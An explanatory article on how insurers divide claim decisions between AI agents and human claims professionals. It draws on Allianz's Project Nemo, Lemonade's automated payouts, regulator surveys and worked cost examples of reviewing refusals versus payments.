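# Who decides the payout: human authority and audit agents in AI insurance claims processing

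## How an insurance claim is decided and where AI enters

An insurance claim is a request for payment under a policy after a loss, such as a burst pipe or a cancelled flight. The insurer checks whether the policy covers the loss, works out what it owes, and then pays, reduces or refuses the claim. Employees once did all of this by hand. Computers took over much of the record lookup and arithmetic, and some insurers now also give the checking to teams of AI agents, which are programs built on language models. Each agent has one task, such as reading the policy or comparing an invoice with usual prices. An insurer may add an audit agent to review the other agents' work and summarise it for a person. Opinions differ on whether a person should make the binding decision on every claim, a person should be required only to refuse a claim, or software should decide while people supervise from a distance.

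Adjusters have traditionally decided claims. *Chapter 18 Adjusters*, from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC), defines an adjuster as someone who investigates claims, determines coverage and inspects damage, and who may also set the amount and negotiate a settlement. Staff adjusters work for the insurer, independent adjusters represent it under contract, and public adjusters act for the policyholder. A "claims professional" is an employee or licensed adjuster with authority to accept, reduce or refuse a claim on the insurer's behalf.

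### From notice to dispute

Suppose a dishwasher hose splits while a family is out, and water ruins the kitchen floor. The family starts the claim by notifying the insurer of what happened and when. The dates are facts, but whether a report two months later came too late depends on the policy wording, and on judgement if the wording asks only for "prompt" notice.

The insurer then checks cover. It can confirm from a database that the policy was in force that day, but whether the policy covers this kind of event depends on the wording. Many home policies pay for a sudden escape of water but exclude a slow leak, so the decision depends on whether the hose split that afternoon or had dripped for months. Because nobody saw it happen, the adjuster has to infer the cause from the state of the hose, the rot in the boards and the family's account.

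Setting the amount mixes facts, company rules and judgement even more closely. *Robinson-Smith v. Government Employees Insurance* (Friedman, 2004), a US district court opinion on overtime pay, describes how car damage adjusters at the insurer GEICO worked. For each damaged part, the adjuster first determined whether the accident had caused the damage. Software supplied parts prices and paint times, and it flagged a car as a total loss once the estimated repair cost passed 75% of market value. The adjuster estimated the labour time without the software, looked for hidden damage, and in some cases decided how much to deduct for wear. An appeals court later reversed the overtime ruling, as PropertyCasualty360's *GEICO Adjusters Ruled Exempt From Overtime Pay* (2010) reported, but the two sides had essentially agreed on what the job involved.

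Honest people can differ widely over how much a loss is worth. In a case before the Maryland Insurance Administration (2022), a motor insurer put the damage to a car at $6,006.54. The owner had it repaired for $8,697 and asked the insurer for roughly the difference.

Fraud screening usually runs alongside these steps. Some signals are plain facts, such as two claimants submitting the same invoice. Deciding whether the signals indicate dishonesty takes judgement, and that judgement is serious because it concerns the claimant's character as well as the loss.

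The insurer uses these findings to decide whether to pay the claim in full, pay less or refuse it. Refusing a claim, or paying less than the claimant asked for, is called an adverse decision. Making a payment is mostly a matter of checking the payee and account and subtracting the deductible. A claimant who disagrees with the outcome can dispute it, first with the insurer and then outside it. In Australia, the Financial Rights Legal Centre explains, a customer can complain free of charge to AFCA, the financial complaints body, whose decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it.

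### Payout authority

Payout authority is the power to bind the insurer to pay, reduce or refuse a claim. Insurers limit it by dollar amount. A letter from the U.S. Department of Labor (2002) about one group of adjusters described individual limits that ran from $3,000 to more than $50,000. Adjusters had full and final authority to settle claims within their limits and recommended settlements to a supervisor for claims above them. At GEICO the limits were $10,000 for junior car damage adjusters and $15,000 for the next grade.

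More recent figures are similar, though insurers usually keep them confidential. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a blog that takes the policyholder's side, puts the limit at a few thousand dollars for new field adjusters and $20,000 to $50,000 for experienced ones. Insurers write these limits into tables called authority matrices and configure their claims software to enforce them. The enforced limit is an early form of approval gate, a technical control that blocks an action, such as a payment, until an authorised person confirms it.

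A person's authority depends on more than a money limit. GEICO's car damage adjusters could pay up to $10,000 or $15,000 but could not deny the company's liability. They could strike out individual items that they thought the accident had not caused, which left the claimant with less than the full estimate. An adjuster who could not refuse a claim could therefore still decide part of it against the claimant.

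Recommending, deciding and being responsible are separate roles in a claim, although people often call all of them "handling" it. An adjuster who values a loss at $80,000 but can approve only up to $50,000 makes a recommendation. The supervisor who approves the figure makes the decision, and the insurer is responsible for both. *Claims handling and settling* (2025), from Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, similarly lists assessing liability, accepting or rejecting a claim, quantifying it, offering a settlement and paying as separate activities. A builder who only carries out repairs for an insurer generally needs no licence for claims handling, but a builder with authority to reject claims falls into a category that does. The licence holder is responsible for its representatives' conduct even when they exceed their authority.

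In practice, a recommendation can largely determine the decision. According to the Department of Labor, supervisors approved most of the settlements that adjusters recommended above their own limits. The adjusters may usually have been right, or the supervisors may have had little to go on except the adjusters' reports, and the approval rate does not show which. The same uncertainty arises with a recommendation agent, an AI agent that does one task on a claim and reports a finding but has no power to act on it. An insurer can also configure software to decide claims, but the insurer remains responsible, because claimants cannot sue a program and regulators cannot take away a program's licence.

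### Two kinds of error

An insurer can refuse or underpay a valid claim, or it can pay an invalid one. A wrongful refusal hurts the claimant, who may have to live with a ruined floor while disputing the decision. The insurer can also lose money. The Department of Labor noted that an adjuster who wrongly recommends denying even a small claim may expose the company to significant extra damages for bad faith. But this happens only if the claimant notices the error and pursues it.

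Insurers call money paid out beyond what policies require "leakage". The insurer bears the immediate cost, and other policyholders share it to the extent that it raises their premiums. Few people who are overpaid complain, so the insurer has to look for these errors itself by auditing files.

For a given quality of evidence, reducing either wrongful refusals or wrongful payments tends to increase the other. Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a screening model flags 75% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. An insurer that refused every flagged claim would refuse 30 fraudulent claims and 48 honest ones, even though the model correctly clears 95% of honest claims. A stricter threshold for flagging would spare some of those 48 but let more fraud through. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, and the outcome depends on how well a person or AI system investigates.

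### Rules, predictive models and language-model agents

Insurers apply the word "AI" to different kinds of software. GEICO's 75% threshold for total losses was a fixed rule. A person chose the number, and the same inputs always gave the same result. The definitions in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* exclude predetermined procedures like this one. A reviewer can read a fixed rule and see why it produced a given result, even if the rule is a bad one.

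Developers train a predictive model on thousands of past claims with known outcomes. The model then gives each new claim a score, such as a probability of fraud or an expected repair cost. According to EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, most of the AI that European insurers were using by 2024 was of this type. Its scores can be misleading when new claims differ from the old ones or when the old decisions were wrong.

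Language-model agents can work with text and images that nobody has sorted into fields. An agent can read a policy, extract the items from a plumber's invoice, look up the weather on the day of the loss and write up its findings. Software is now used for questions of wording and judgement that fixed rules mostly left to people. But a language model can also produce a fluent statement that is false, such as citing an exclusion that the policy does not contain. The three kinds of software often work together. For example, an agent may read the documents, a predictive model may score the fraud risk and a fixed rule may send any claim above $5,000 to a supervisor.

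### Where people stand in the process

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must act before a decision on an individual claim takes effect. AI agents might check a $300 spoiled-food claim and draft a recommendation, but the insurer doesn't pay or refuse the claim until a claims professional confirms the recommendation. Allianz's Project Nemo, which the next section describes, follows this design.

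Under system-level supervision, people monitor the whole system and can intervene, but do not approve each claim. A motor insurer might let software settle windscreen claims while a small team tracks the rates of payment and refusal, rechecks a sample of files each week and can switch the software off. One health insurer in the NAIC survey said it monitors for changes in data inputs and anomalous results, with periodic testing that depends on how risky the model is.

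Straight-through processing means handling a claim from filing to payment without a person deciding it. For example, a traveller reports a delayed flight, the software confirms the delay against airport data, and the policy's fixed sum reaches the traveller's account within minutes. The term describes how a single claim is handled, so people may still be supervising the system as a whole. An insurer can also use straight-through processing for small, clear claims and keep a human in the loop for the rest.

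### How health claims differ

The flight delay claim suits automation because there is little to dispute. The kitchen floor claim is harder, but the loss has already happened, repairers can price it, and a later payment can usually correct a mistake. Health claims can lack all of these features. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, explains that an insurer may review a treatment before the patient receives it (prior authorisation), during it or afterwards. If the insurer refuses beforehand, the patient may go without the treatment, and a payment months later does not undo that.

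Some decisions on health claims are administrative, such as whether the plan excludes a service, and these resemble the cover check on a home policy. Others depend on medical necessity, meaning whether this patient needs this treatment. Two people with the same diagnosis and policy can be entitled to different decisions because their medical histories differ. KFF therefore says much of this work needs individual and sometimes clinical review, which an algorithm may cut short if no person applies judgement. For the same reason, a claims professional who can value a damaged car may not be qualified to decide a disputed course of treatment.

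### How widely insurers use AI

The fullest American figures come from health insurance. Sixteen states required large health insurers to answer the NAIC survey, and 84% of the 93 companies that responded said they were using AI or machine learning. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, so the figure probably understates present use (NAIC, 2025). The survey used a broad definition, including some long-established statistical models.

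Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the work, reported in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) that 70% of the health insurers surveyed had AI in production for fraud detection, 62% for claims adjudication (working out what a submitted claim should pay) and 29% for prior authorisation. Among the 76 companies that sold individual plans, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring AI to approve prior authorisation requests, and only 9 to deny them. Overall, 92% of health insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI, compared with 88% of private motor insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers. The motor and home surveys left out some of the statistical models that the health survey counted, so the differences between types of insurance are only approximate.

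An insurer can use AI on claims without letting it decide them. The NAIC survey asked companies to divide their algorithms between automation, with no human intervention when the algorithm runs; augmentation, where the model suggests an answer and a person decides; and support, where the model only provides information. Of 84 companies, 54 reported that none of their algorithms were automated, 21 reported 5%, and two reported 75%. These are shares of algorithms, and one algorithm may process millions of claims while another handles a few hundred, so the answers cannot show what share of claims went through without a person. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it meant the number of decisions or their impact.

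The most recent European evidence concerns generative AI, which includes language models. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) collected responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries. EIOPA (2026) announced in February that nearly two-thirds already used the technology, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Internal tasks, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses. The insurers named hallucinations, or inaccurate outputs, as the leading risk.

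AI agents were still rare. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 84 of the 957 uses insurers listed were agentic, and that these were mainly in early development. Forty-nine of them were for dealing with customers and 35 for back-office work. *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, another legal summary, by Mitton and Smith (2026), says these insurers still treat keeping a human in the loop as a core principle and have limited appetite for letting agents act freely, particularly towards customers. According to DLA Piper, the industry expects agents to spread into claims, underwriting and fraud detection over the next three to five years.

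## The view that a professional should decide every payout

Some insurers want a claims professional to decide every payout, even on claims small and simple enough for software to settle alone. In their view, AI agents may do all the checking but should only recommend a decision. Project Nemo, which the German insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, applies this approach to claims for food that spoils in power cuts. Nearly all the public information about Nemo comes from Allianz, chiefly from its November 2025 article *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*.

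Allianz chose a kind of claim that suits automation. Home contents policies typically cover food lost when severe weather cuts the power, and Allianz set the threshold for spoiled-food claims at AUD 500. These claims arrive in large numbers after a storm or flood, when claims teams are busiest with bigger losses. Thomas Baach, a managing director at Allianz Technology, said that for this reason a spoiled-food claim could take four days or more, although it looks simple to the customer.

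### How the seven agents handle a claim

Allianz explains the process through an imagined customer called Laura. A storm leaves her home in Adelaide without power for 20 hours, AUD 250 worth of food goes bad, and she files a claim online.

The planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees it to keep the data secure. The coverage agent then checks whether Laura's policy covers food spoiled in severe weather. The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, though Allianz doesn't describe those signs. The payout agent calculates the payment and reports it to the planner.

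The audit agent runs last. It reviews the process, summarizes what the other agents decided and passes the summary to a claims professional, who decides on the payment. According to Allianz, less than five minutes pass between Laura filing her claim and the human review.

These checks leave some of Laura's account unconfirmed. A storm over Adelaide makes a power cut plausible, but it doesn't prove that her street lost power for 20 hours or that her fridge held AUD 250 worth of food. Allianz mentions no check with the electricity company. For a claim this small, an insurer may sensibly take the customer's word for the rest, and a professional who approves the payout is partly deciding to do that.

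### Why Allianz wants a person to decide

Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, gave responsibility as the first reason. She said the agents make recommendations, but "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". The insurer remains responsible in any case, so the rule mainly matters inside the company. When each file names the person who decided it, a manager can ask that person why Laura received nothing, and can retrain them or lower their authority limit if the answer is poor.

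Janssen also spoke of fairness, empathy and human judgement. Allianz gives no example of these changing the result of a food claim, but they could matter if the nearest weather station recorded only a moderate wind while a gust brought down a power line in Laura's street. The weather agent might report that it found no matching event. A claims professional could phone Laura or look up the outage before deciding.

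That example concerns a refusal, but supporters of human decisions on every claim have two good reasons to include approvals. First, a claim can be partly paid and partly refused. If the payout agent allows Laura AUD 180 of her AUD 250, the software may record an approval even though she was refused the other AUD 70. Second, software can repeat one mistake across every claim from the same storm. A professional who confirms each payment could notice that the agents have approved 30 claims from a suburb that never lost power. Otherwise the insurer might find out only in a later audit.

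Allianz's remaining reason is that automating small claims frees staff for other work. Baach argued that it gives them more time for large claims, and Allianz adds that they can spend it on complex or emotionally sensitive cases. A family whose house has flooded probably needs a skilled adjuster more than Laura does.

How much staff time this frees depends on how long each review takes. If a storm produces 5,000 food claims, reviewing them would take 250 hours at three minutes each, or about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. The shorter review frees far more staff for the flooded houses, but it leaves little time to question the audit agent's summary and exercise the careful judgement that justifies having a person decide.

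### Other insurers and other tools

Allianz had already applied the same rule to larger claims. In 2024 it launched Insurance Copilot, a language-model assistant for claims handlers, for motor claims in Austria, and it later extended the tool to property claims. The tool summarises the file, compares invoices with the incident description, points out discrepancies and drafts emails. Allianz says skilled professionals must make critical decisions, such as those on coverage and payouts, for reasons of accountability and compliance.

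A handler using Insurance Copilot works through the claim, asking the tool questions and verifying what it returns. A professional reviewing a Nemo claim starts from the audit agent's summary after the agents have finished. Both have authority over the payout, but the Copilot user has had more chance to form an opinion before seeing a recommendation.

Swiss Re takes a similar position on corporate claims, which are far more complicated. Its *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* describes ClaimsGenAI, a tool its corporate insurance arm has used since mid-2024. The business handles more than 40,000 claims a year, and one loss can generate hundreds or thousands of documents. ClaimsGenAI sorts the documents and looks for signs of fraud or signs that a third party should bear the cost. It can then route a claim to specialists, but people keep the authority to make decisions.

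In its first year the tool produced over 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities and found hundreds of opportunities to recover money that claims handlers had missed. If each alert concerned a different claim, that would be roughly one claim in 40. Swiss Re says it turned a "significant share" of the suspicious cases into savings, but it doesn't give the number of false alarms. The results show that software can find things people overlook, but not how often people correctly rejected its suggestions, which would be better evidence for keeping the decision with them.

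Swiss Re's *Get claims smart* gives an example from life and health insurance. An AI system finds inconsistencies in a claimant's documents, which might be misrepresentation or honest mistakes. The claims expert treats the finding as one of many inputs.

Swiss Re's *AI in Life & Health underwriting and claims* also acknowledges the main weakness of this arrangement, which is that people frequently accept inaccurate AI recommendations without spotting the errors, a tendency known as automation bias. It suggests adding "productive friction", such as having someone play devil's advocate. That takes time, though, and speed is much of what the insurer is trying to offer on an AUD 250 food claim.

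Insurers and journalists can also use much the same words for looser arrangements. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* says in its opening highlights that Allianz Partners, Allianz's travel and assistance business, kept "humans in the decision seat" when it cut claims processing from days to minutes. Further down, the article says only that the company kept people involved in oversight, which could mean no more than supervising the system as a whole.

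### What the public wants

Allianz calls its rule a commitment to trust, and American opinion offers some support. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, which Pew ran in June 2026 and published on October 29. Pew asked whether AI should do each of eight healthcare tasks alone, do it with a final human review, or have no part in it.

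Deciding health insurance claims was the least popular of the eight uses of AI. Only 5% of respondents would let AI decide claims without human review, and 46% wanted it to have no role in those decisions. For translating between patients and staff, 26% would accept AI alone and 12% wanted no AI. Among Asian adults, 65% were open to AI having some role in claims decisions, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. People with more education and higher incomes were more open to AI on all eight tasks.

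Eileen Yam, the lead author, summed up the general attitude in an interview in Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026): "They want a human in the loop doing final reviews." Nemo's design is close to that, but the 46% who want AI kept out of claim decisions might still object, because seven agents check the file before a person looks at it. The survey gives strong evidence against letting AI decide health claims alone and weaker evidence for having a person confirm what AI has prepared.

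These answers are also hard to apply to claims for spoiled food. Pew found that acceptance depends on what is at stake, and a refused operation matters far more than a refused grocery bill. The survey treated deciding a claim as one task, so we can't tell from it whether people would mind software that could approve claims but not refuse them. A customer who has just lost a fridge full of food might well prefer being paid that night to waiting until the next day for a person to decide.

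Some of the distrust may be of insurers rather than AI. Insurance Journal reported that patients trust doctors more than health insurers to use AI in patients' interests. In Britain, Allianz UK's *Nine in ten claimants say their insurance paid out* (2026) found that 78% of consumers believe insurers look for loopholes to avoid paying, yet 90% of recent claimants in the same study said their insurer had paid in full or in part. Customers who suspect an insurer's motives have little reason to feel reassured when one of its employees makes the decision, although a human decision-maker does give them someone to argue with.

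### How much time Nemo saves

Janssen said in November 2025 that Nemo was cutting the time to process and settle a claim by 80%. Baach said claims under AUD 500 used to take several days and now took one day or a few hours.

The agents finish within five minutes, so when a claim takes several hours, nearly all of the delay comes afterwards, while the claim waits for a professional, the professional reviews it and the payment goes through. Allianz hasn't said how the time divides between these stages. If most of it is spent waiting for a reviewer, faster agents would make almost no difference to Laura, and Allianz could speed up her payment only by adding reviewers, shortening reviews or paying some claims without a review.

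The company has also given two figures for how long these claims used to take. In November 2025 it said four days or more. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, gives an earlier time of around seven days and a new time of less than one. The two figures are compatible, but they imply different savings. An 80% cut from four days leaves about 19 hours. From seven days it leaves about 34 hours, which is longer than Allianz's reported time of less than one day. Going from seven days to under one is a cut of more than 85%.

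Neither article gives the number of claims behind its figures or the period they cover. The period matters because Baach described delays during natural disasters, when staff were busy elsewhere. If the newer figure includes quieter weeks, part of the improvement would have happened without the agents. A fair test would compare claims from similar storms before and after the launch, or send some claims from the same storm through the old process.

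In April 2026 Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious. Announcing that Nemo had won an innovation award from the comparison firm Canstar, it said the group had "piloted" the system in Australia and that the system had the "potential" to cut average times by around 80%. Janssen had presented the same saving as already achieved. A pilot could have cut times by 80% on the claims it handled while the company still hoped for the same result across all food claims, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference. *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says*, a report in the Australian trade press on the company's November claims, had already used the word "pilot".

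### Whether a person still approves every payment

In November 2025, Janssen said, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." The article containing this statement was still on Allianz's website in early December 2026.

Allianz's March 2026 description of Nemo has a different emphasis. Allianz says that Nemo escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers and that it trains staff to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations, but it doesn't say who approves the claims that the agents recommend paying. Perhaps ordinary claims staff confirm the payments and senior colleagues handle possible refusals, which would fit the earlier statement. The wording would also fit a system that pays clear claims automatically and sends only the doubtful ones to people. No source says that Allianz changed its policy, and a difference in emphasis between two articles for the general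 public is weak evidence that it did.

Allianz's general statements don't resolve the question, because the company uses "human in the loop" for several arrangements. In its principles for responsible AI, the phrase means that designated people monitor a system and can step in to correct it, which is closer to system-level supervision. On a question-and-answer page published five days after the March article, Allianz says employees "review critical cases" and also that they remain the final decision-makers. They can overrule the AI, they carry out sample checks, and a person always takes over when a customer complains. Yet Allianz applies the same principles to its pet insurance in Germany, where software settles about half of claims without a person deciding them.

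In January 2026, Allianz and the AI company Anthropic announced a partnership to develop agents for work such as motor and health claims. Allianz employees are to take over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". The companies also plan systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources. Such a log would help a reviewer check the basis for a summary, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to approve a payment.

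More recent statements add little about Nemo. At a press event in July 2026, board member Sirma Boshnakova said AI would let Allianz be there for customers on Sunday evenings "even when no employees are working" (Stockheim, *Trust as a Strategy*, 2026). She was speaking about customer service in general, including help with car damage. If a claims professional had to decide every payout, software could receive and check Laura's claim on a Sunday evening, but she would have to wait for her money until a professional was on duty.

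### What Allianz has not published

Allianz has not disclosed how many claims Nemo has handled, what proportion its agents recommend refusing, how often the agents are wrong, how often staff override them or how long a review takes. The company says the process is faster, but without these figures outsiders cannot tell whether the professional at the end of it improves the decisions.

The company probably holds some of this information. Its March 2026 article mentions management dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. But if "outcome" means the decision a professional made after reading the audit agent's summary, the comparison measures how often the professional and the AI agree, and can miss mistakes they share. For example, the dashboard would record a match if the weather agent wrongly reported that there was no storm, the summary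 repeated this and the professional refused the claim.

A low override rate would be as hard to interpret as the supervisors' high approval rate in the Department of Labor's letter, because it could mean either that the agents were right or that the reviewers approved whatever they saw. To find out which, Allianz could ask experienced adjusters to decide a random sample of claims from the original documents, without seeing the agents' findings, and then compare their decisions with those of the agents and the reviewers. It could also put a few claims with known errors in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

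## The view that software may pay but only people may refuse

If software could pay claims but not refuse them, Laura would receive her AUD 250 as soon as the software approved her claim, even on a Sunday evening. A claims professional would see the file only if the software proposed paying her less than she claimed, or nothing.

The argument for this view is that wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly paying one. If an insurer wrongly pays a food claim of AUD 250, it can absorb the loss and build it into its prices. A wrong refusal withholds money owed to a household that has already paid for the cover, and many households won't dispute a decision over AUD 250.

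The argument is weaker for large claims, because a wrong payment of AUD 80,000 is a serious loss. Supporters can therefore set an amount above which a person decides whether to pay or refuse. The argument also assumes that a payment harms only the insurer, which isn't always true. When a motor insurer pays the other driver, it may in effect accept that its own customer caused the accident, and that customer may pay more for cover the next year. A payment like that needs the same care as a refusal.

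### How insurers divide the work

Allianz pays some pet insurance claims in Germany automatically. Customers upload documents such as a vet's invoice, software reads them, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the result is uncertain, the system sends the claim to a member of staff. Allianz reports that it processed 49.7% of these claims fully automatically in 2025, and that customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours.

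But software can also establish with certainty that a claim should fail, for instance because the invoice is dated before the policy began. In its account, Allianz does not say whether the German system refuses such a claim itself or passes it to a person. The company's practice with Australian food claims is closer to a rule that only people may refuse, because potential rejections go to experienced handlers.

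The American insurer Lemonade built its reputation on instant payment. It sells home, renters, car and pet insurance to about 3.5 million customers, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*. Customers file claims by chatting with a bot called AI Jim. When a customer claimed $979 for a stolen parka in December 2016, the bot checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms and approved the payment within three seconds (Claims Journal, 2017). An early company blog post, quoted in Insurance Post's *Pop goes the bad rep*, said the bot would "either pay claims instantly or call in the human Jim".

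By the end of 2025 Lemonade had automated roughly 55% of its claims, according to its annual report to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*). Its claims bot assigns claims to human specialists if it isn't authorised to settle them or detects a problem.

In 2021 Lemonade tweeted that it looked for "non-verbal cues" in the videos customers record about their claims, and many readers took this to mean that AI was judging people by their faces. The company told Fortune (2021) that it had been wrong to post the tweet. In a blog post, Lemonade (2021) wrote, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." It explained that AI is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, and that AI has shown bias against some communities.

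The annual report for 2025 is hard to reconcile with that promise. In it, Lemonade says that claims are "often paid or declined" through AI Jim within seconds, which is too fast for a person to have read the file. In a statement quoted by Mind Matters (2021), a technology news site, the company said that its AI would never decide to reject a claim, but that the chatbot could reject one "based on rules". This may explain the discrepancy, because the software might refuse a claim when the policy had lapsed, while a person would decide any refusal that depended on a model's judgement.

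Lemonade's two reasons support this distinction because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but the argument from asymmetry doesn't support it. If a database wrongly lists a policy as lapsed, the customer loses the same amount of money whether a rule or a model refuses the claim, and the rule will keep refusing until somebody corrects the record. So an insurer that accepts the asymmetry should have people check refusals made by fixed rules too.

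Consultants now recommend a similar division of work in health insurance, where some laws restrict only denials. In *Agentic AI's Advantage for Health Insurers* (Storms, Burgdorf and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy BCG estimates that AI agents can automate 60% to 80% of claims reimbursement while people "concentrate on validating rejections" and handle complex or disputed cases. BCG presents human review of every denial as one of several options, and says the choice depends on regulation and how much risk the insurer will accept.

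BCG's main example is a large European insurer that cut processing time per claim from between 30 and 60 minutes to between two and four. The insurer also reduced leakage by 3% to 5% of total payouts, which suggests software can prevent wrongful payments without a person checking each one. However, BCG sells projects of this kind, and it doesn't report how often the new system wrongly reduced or refused a valid claim.

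### An example with 1,000 claims

A hypothetical example compares what an insurer gains by checking refusals and by checking payments. Suppose 1,000 customers each claim AUD 250, and 950 of the claims are valid. The software proposes to refuse 19 valid claims and pay 10 invalid ones.

| | Software proposes to pay | Software proposes to refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 931 | 19 | 950 |
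| Invalid claims | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

If only people may refuse, they review 59 files and the software pays the other 941 claims. At AUD 15 a review, the 59 files cost AUD 885. Reviewers who make no mistakes will prevent the refusal of all 19 valid claims among those files, at a cost of about AUD 47 per valid claim.

Reviewing the other 941 files would cost a further AUD 14,115 and save at most AUD 2,500, by stopping ten wrong payments of AUD 250 each. The insurer would spend about AUD 1,410 to stop each one, so with the same error rates, the extra reviews would break even if claims were about that size. If reviewers caught only half of the invalid claims, the break-even size would double.

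Reviewers of approved claims can also introduce errors by wrongly reducing or refusing payment, the only changes they can make. If they wrongly refused one in 100 of the 931 valid claims, about nine people would lose money that the software would have paid them.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a review. In the example, checking every payment would be worthwhile only if a review cost less than AUD 2.66. For comparison, Lemonade says its cost per pet claim has fallen from US$65 to US$14, though that average may include many claims no person handled. A 30-second glance by someone who costs AUD 60 an hour comes to AUD 0.50, so 941 glances would cover their cost if they stopped just two of the ten wrong payments. But the software has already missed these ten, and a person is unlikely to spot many of them in 30 seconds.

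Unless reviews can be both that quick and effective, an insurer that has people check every small payment needs a reason other than reducing leakage. It might want a named person to answer for each decision, or someone who could notice the same mistake recurring across claims from the same storm.

Checking the refusals, by contrast, costs the insurer AUD 885 in reviews and another AUD 4,750 in payments to the 19 people it would otherwise have refused. It may avoid some complaints and legal costs, but if it looked only at immediate costs, it would cut the reviews that help claimants most. That is a good reason to make human review of refusals a firm rule.

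### Underpayments that count as approvals

A rule that protects people from refusals may do nothing for those who are paid too little. In September 2025 Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, announced that an estimated 270,000 motorists would receive £200 million because some insurers had underpaid claims for stolen or written-off cars. In some cases insurers had automatically deducted money for damage they assumed the car already had. Drivers who had looked after their cars lost out most.

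The average compensation is about £740 per motorist. The regulator reviewed 12 firms that covered around 90% of the market, according to MoneySavingExpert (2025), and insurers are now contacting the affected customers themselves. The insurers could have counted every one of these claims as paid, whether software or staff applied the deductions, so a check on refusals alone would have missed them all.

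Statistics can hide underpayments in the same way. The 90% payment rate in the Allianz UK survey, for example, counts claims that were paid only in part. In *Protecting Policyholders as AI Is Developed for Insurance Claims Handling*, the lawyers Gilinsky and Marlow (2024) use the history of Colossus, a program for valuing injury claims, to warn that insurers may use AI to reduce payments as well as deny them.

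Supporters can reply that a reduced payment is also an adverse decision, so a person should have to approve it. Software can easily apply this rule to Laura's claim by comparing the AUD 250 she asked for with the amount it proposes to pay. The extra work is affordable in the example. If the software proposed to reduce the payment on 100 of the 931 valid claims, people would review 159 files instead of 59, at a cost of AUD 2,385 instead of AUD 885.

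Written-off cars are harder because the owner often asks for what the car was worth and the insurer sets the figure, so there is no requested amount to compare with the payment. The insurer could instead let software pay the full market value from a price guide and require a person to approve any deduction. That would achieve little if the insurer told its staff to apply a standard deduction to every car, so someone also has to examine the deduction itself.

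### Delay as a form of refusal

Software that can't refuse a claim can still leave it waiting for a person. A family that needs the money urgently may find a six-week wait almost as bad as a refusal, and some claimants will give up. The insurer can then keep the money without recording an adverse decision.

Backlogs are a risk. At BCG's European insurer, staff had to process about a third of claims by hand because of their format, which had created a backlog of several weeks before the insurer introduced the agents. Lemonade warns investors in its annual report that its adjusters may be unable to keep up with claims the software doesn't settle. Lemonade (2026) also says it has more than 2.5 times as much premium as four years ago, with fewer employees. Many of those employees don't work on claims, so the figures don't show that its claims staff are short of time.

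Customer reviews offer some support for the concern. *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, by the commercial analytics firm Dimension Labs, found enthusiastic reviews from people with routine claims, some of whom described payouts within minutes. It found much worse experiences among people whose claims were disputed or whose cases didn't reach someone who could help. People with very good or very bad experiences are probably the most likely to write reviews, so the findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

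The main reply is that automatic payment should shorten the queue. If a review takes 15 minutes, the 59 files in the example need about 15 hours of work, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. But claimants benefit only if the insurer keeps enough staff to review those files promptly.

An insurer could guarantee this by setting a deadline, after which the software pays any small claim that nobody has decided. In the example, an insurer that reviewed nothing in time would pay AUD 10,000 for the 40 invalid claims it could have stopped. Reviews would cost only AUD 885, so the deadline would give the insurer a financial reason to staff the queue.

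### What fraudsters can learn

Once people know that an insurer pays certain claims without human review, some will design claims to qualify. If software pays food claims under AUD 500 without review, a fraudster can claim AUD 490 after every storm. The ten invalid payments in the example might be an underestimate, because the number could grow as more people learned of the limit.

The number of invalid claims would have to grow a lot before reviewing every payment made financial sense. If there were still 931 valid claims, each claim was still worth AUD 250 and each review still cost AUD 15, the insurer would break even once about 60 invalid claims were getting through. A random sample of paid claims could reveal the increase before it reached that point, and the insurer could then lower the limit for automatic payment or temporarily restore human review. Random checks would also mean that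 no fraudster could be sure a paid claim would go unchecked.

Fraudsters can also learn what human reviewers tend to miss. A reviewer who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the same person has claimed under three names. Lemonade uses facial recognition on claim videos to find such cases and sends them to human investigators, who decide whether they are fraud. The software can still miss patterns that people would find suspicious, and Lemonade's annual report lists overpaid claims among the risks of its algorithms.

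### Reviewers who expect to refuse

A reviewer who sees only proposed refusals may come to assume that most claimants in the queue don't deserve to be paid. In the example, this is true, since 40 of the 59 claims are invalid. But a reviewer who always agreed with the software would be right about two-thirds of the time and still refuse all 19 valid claims.

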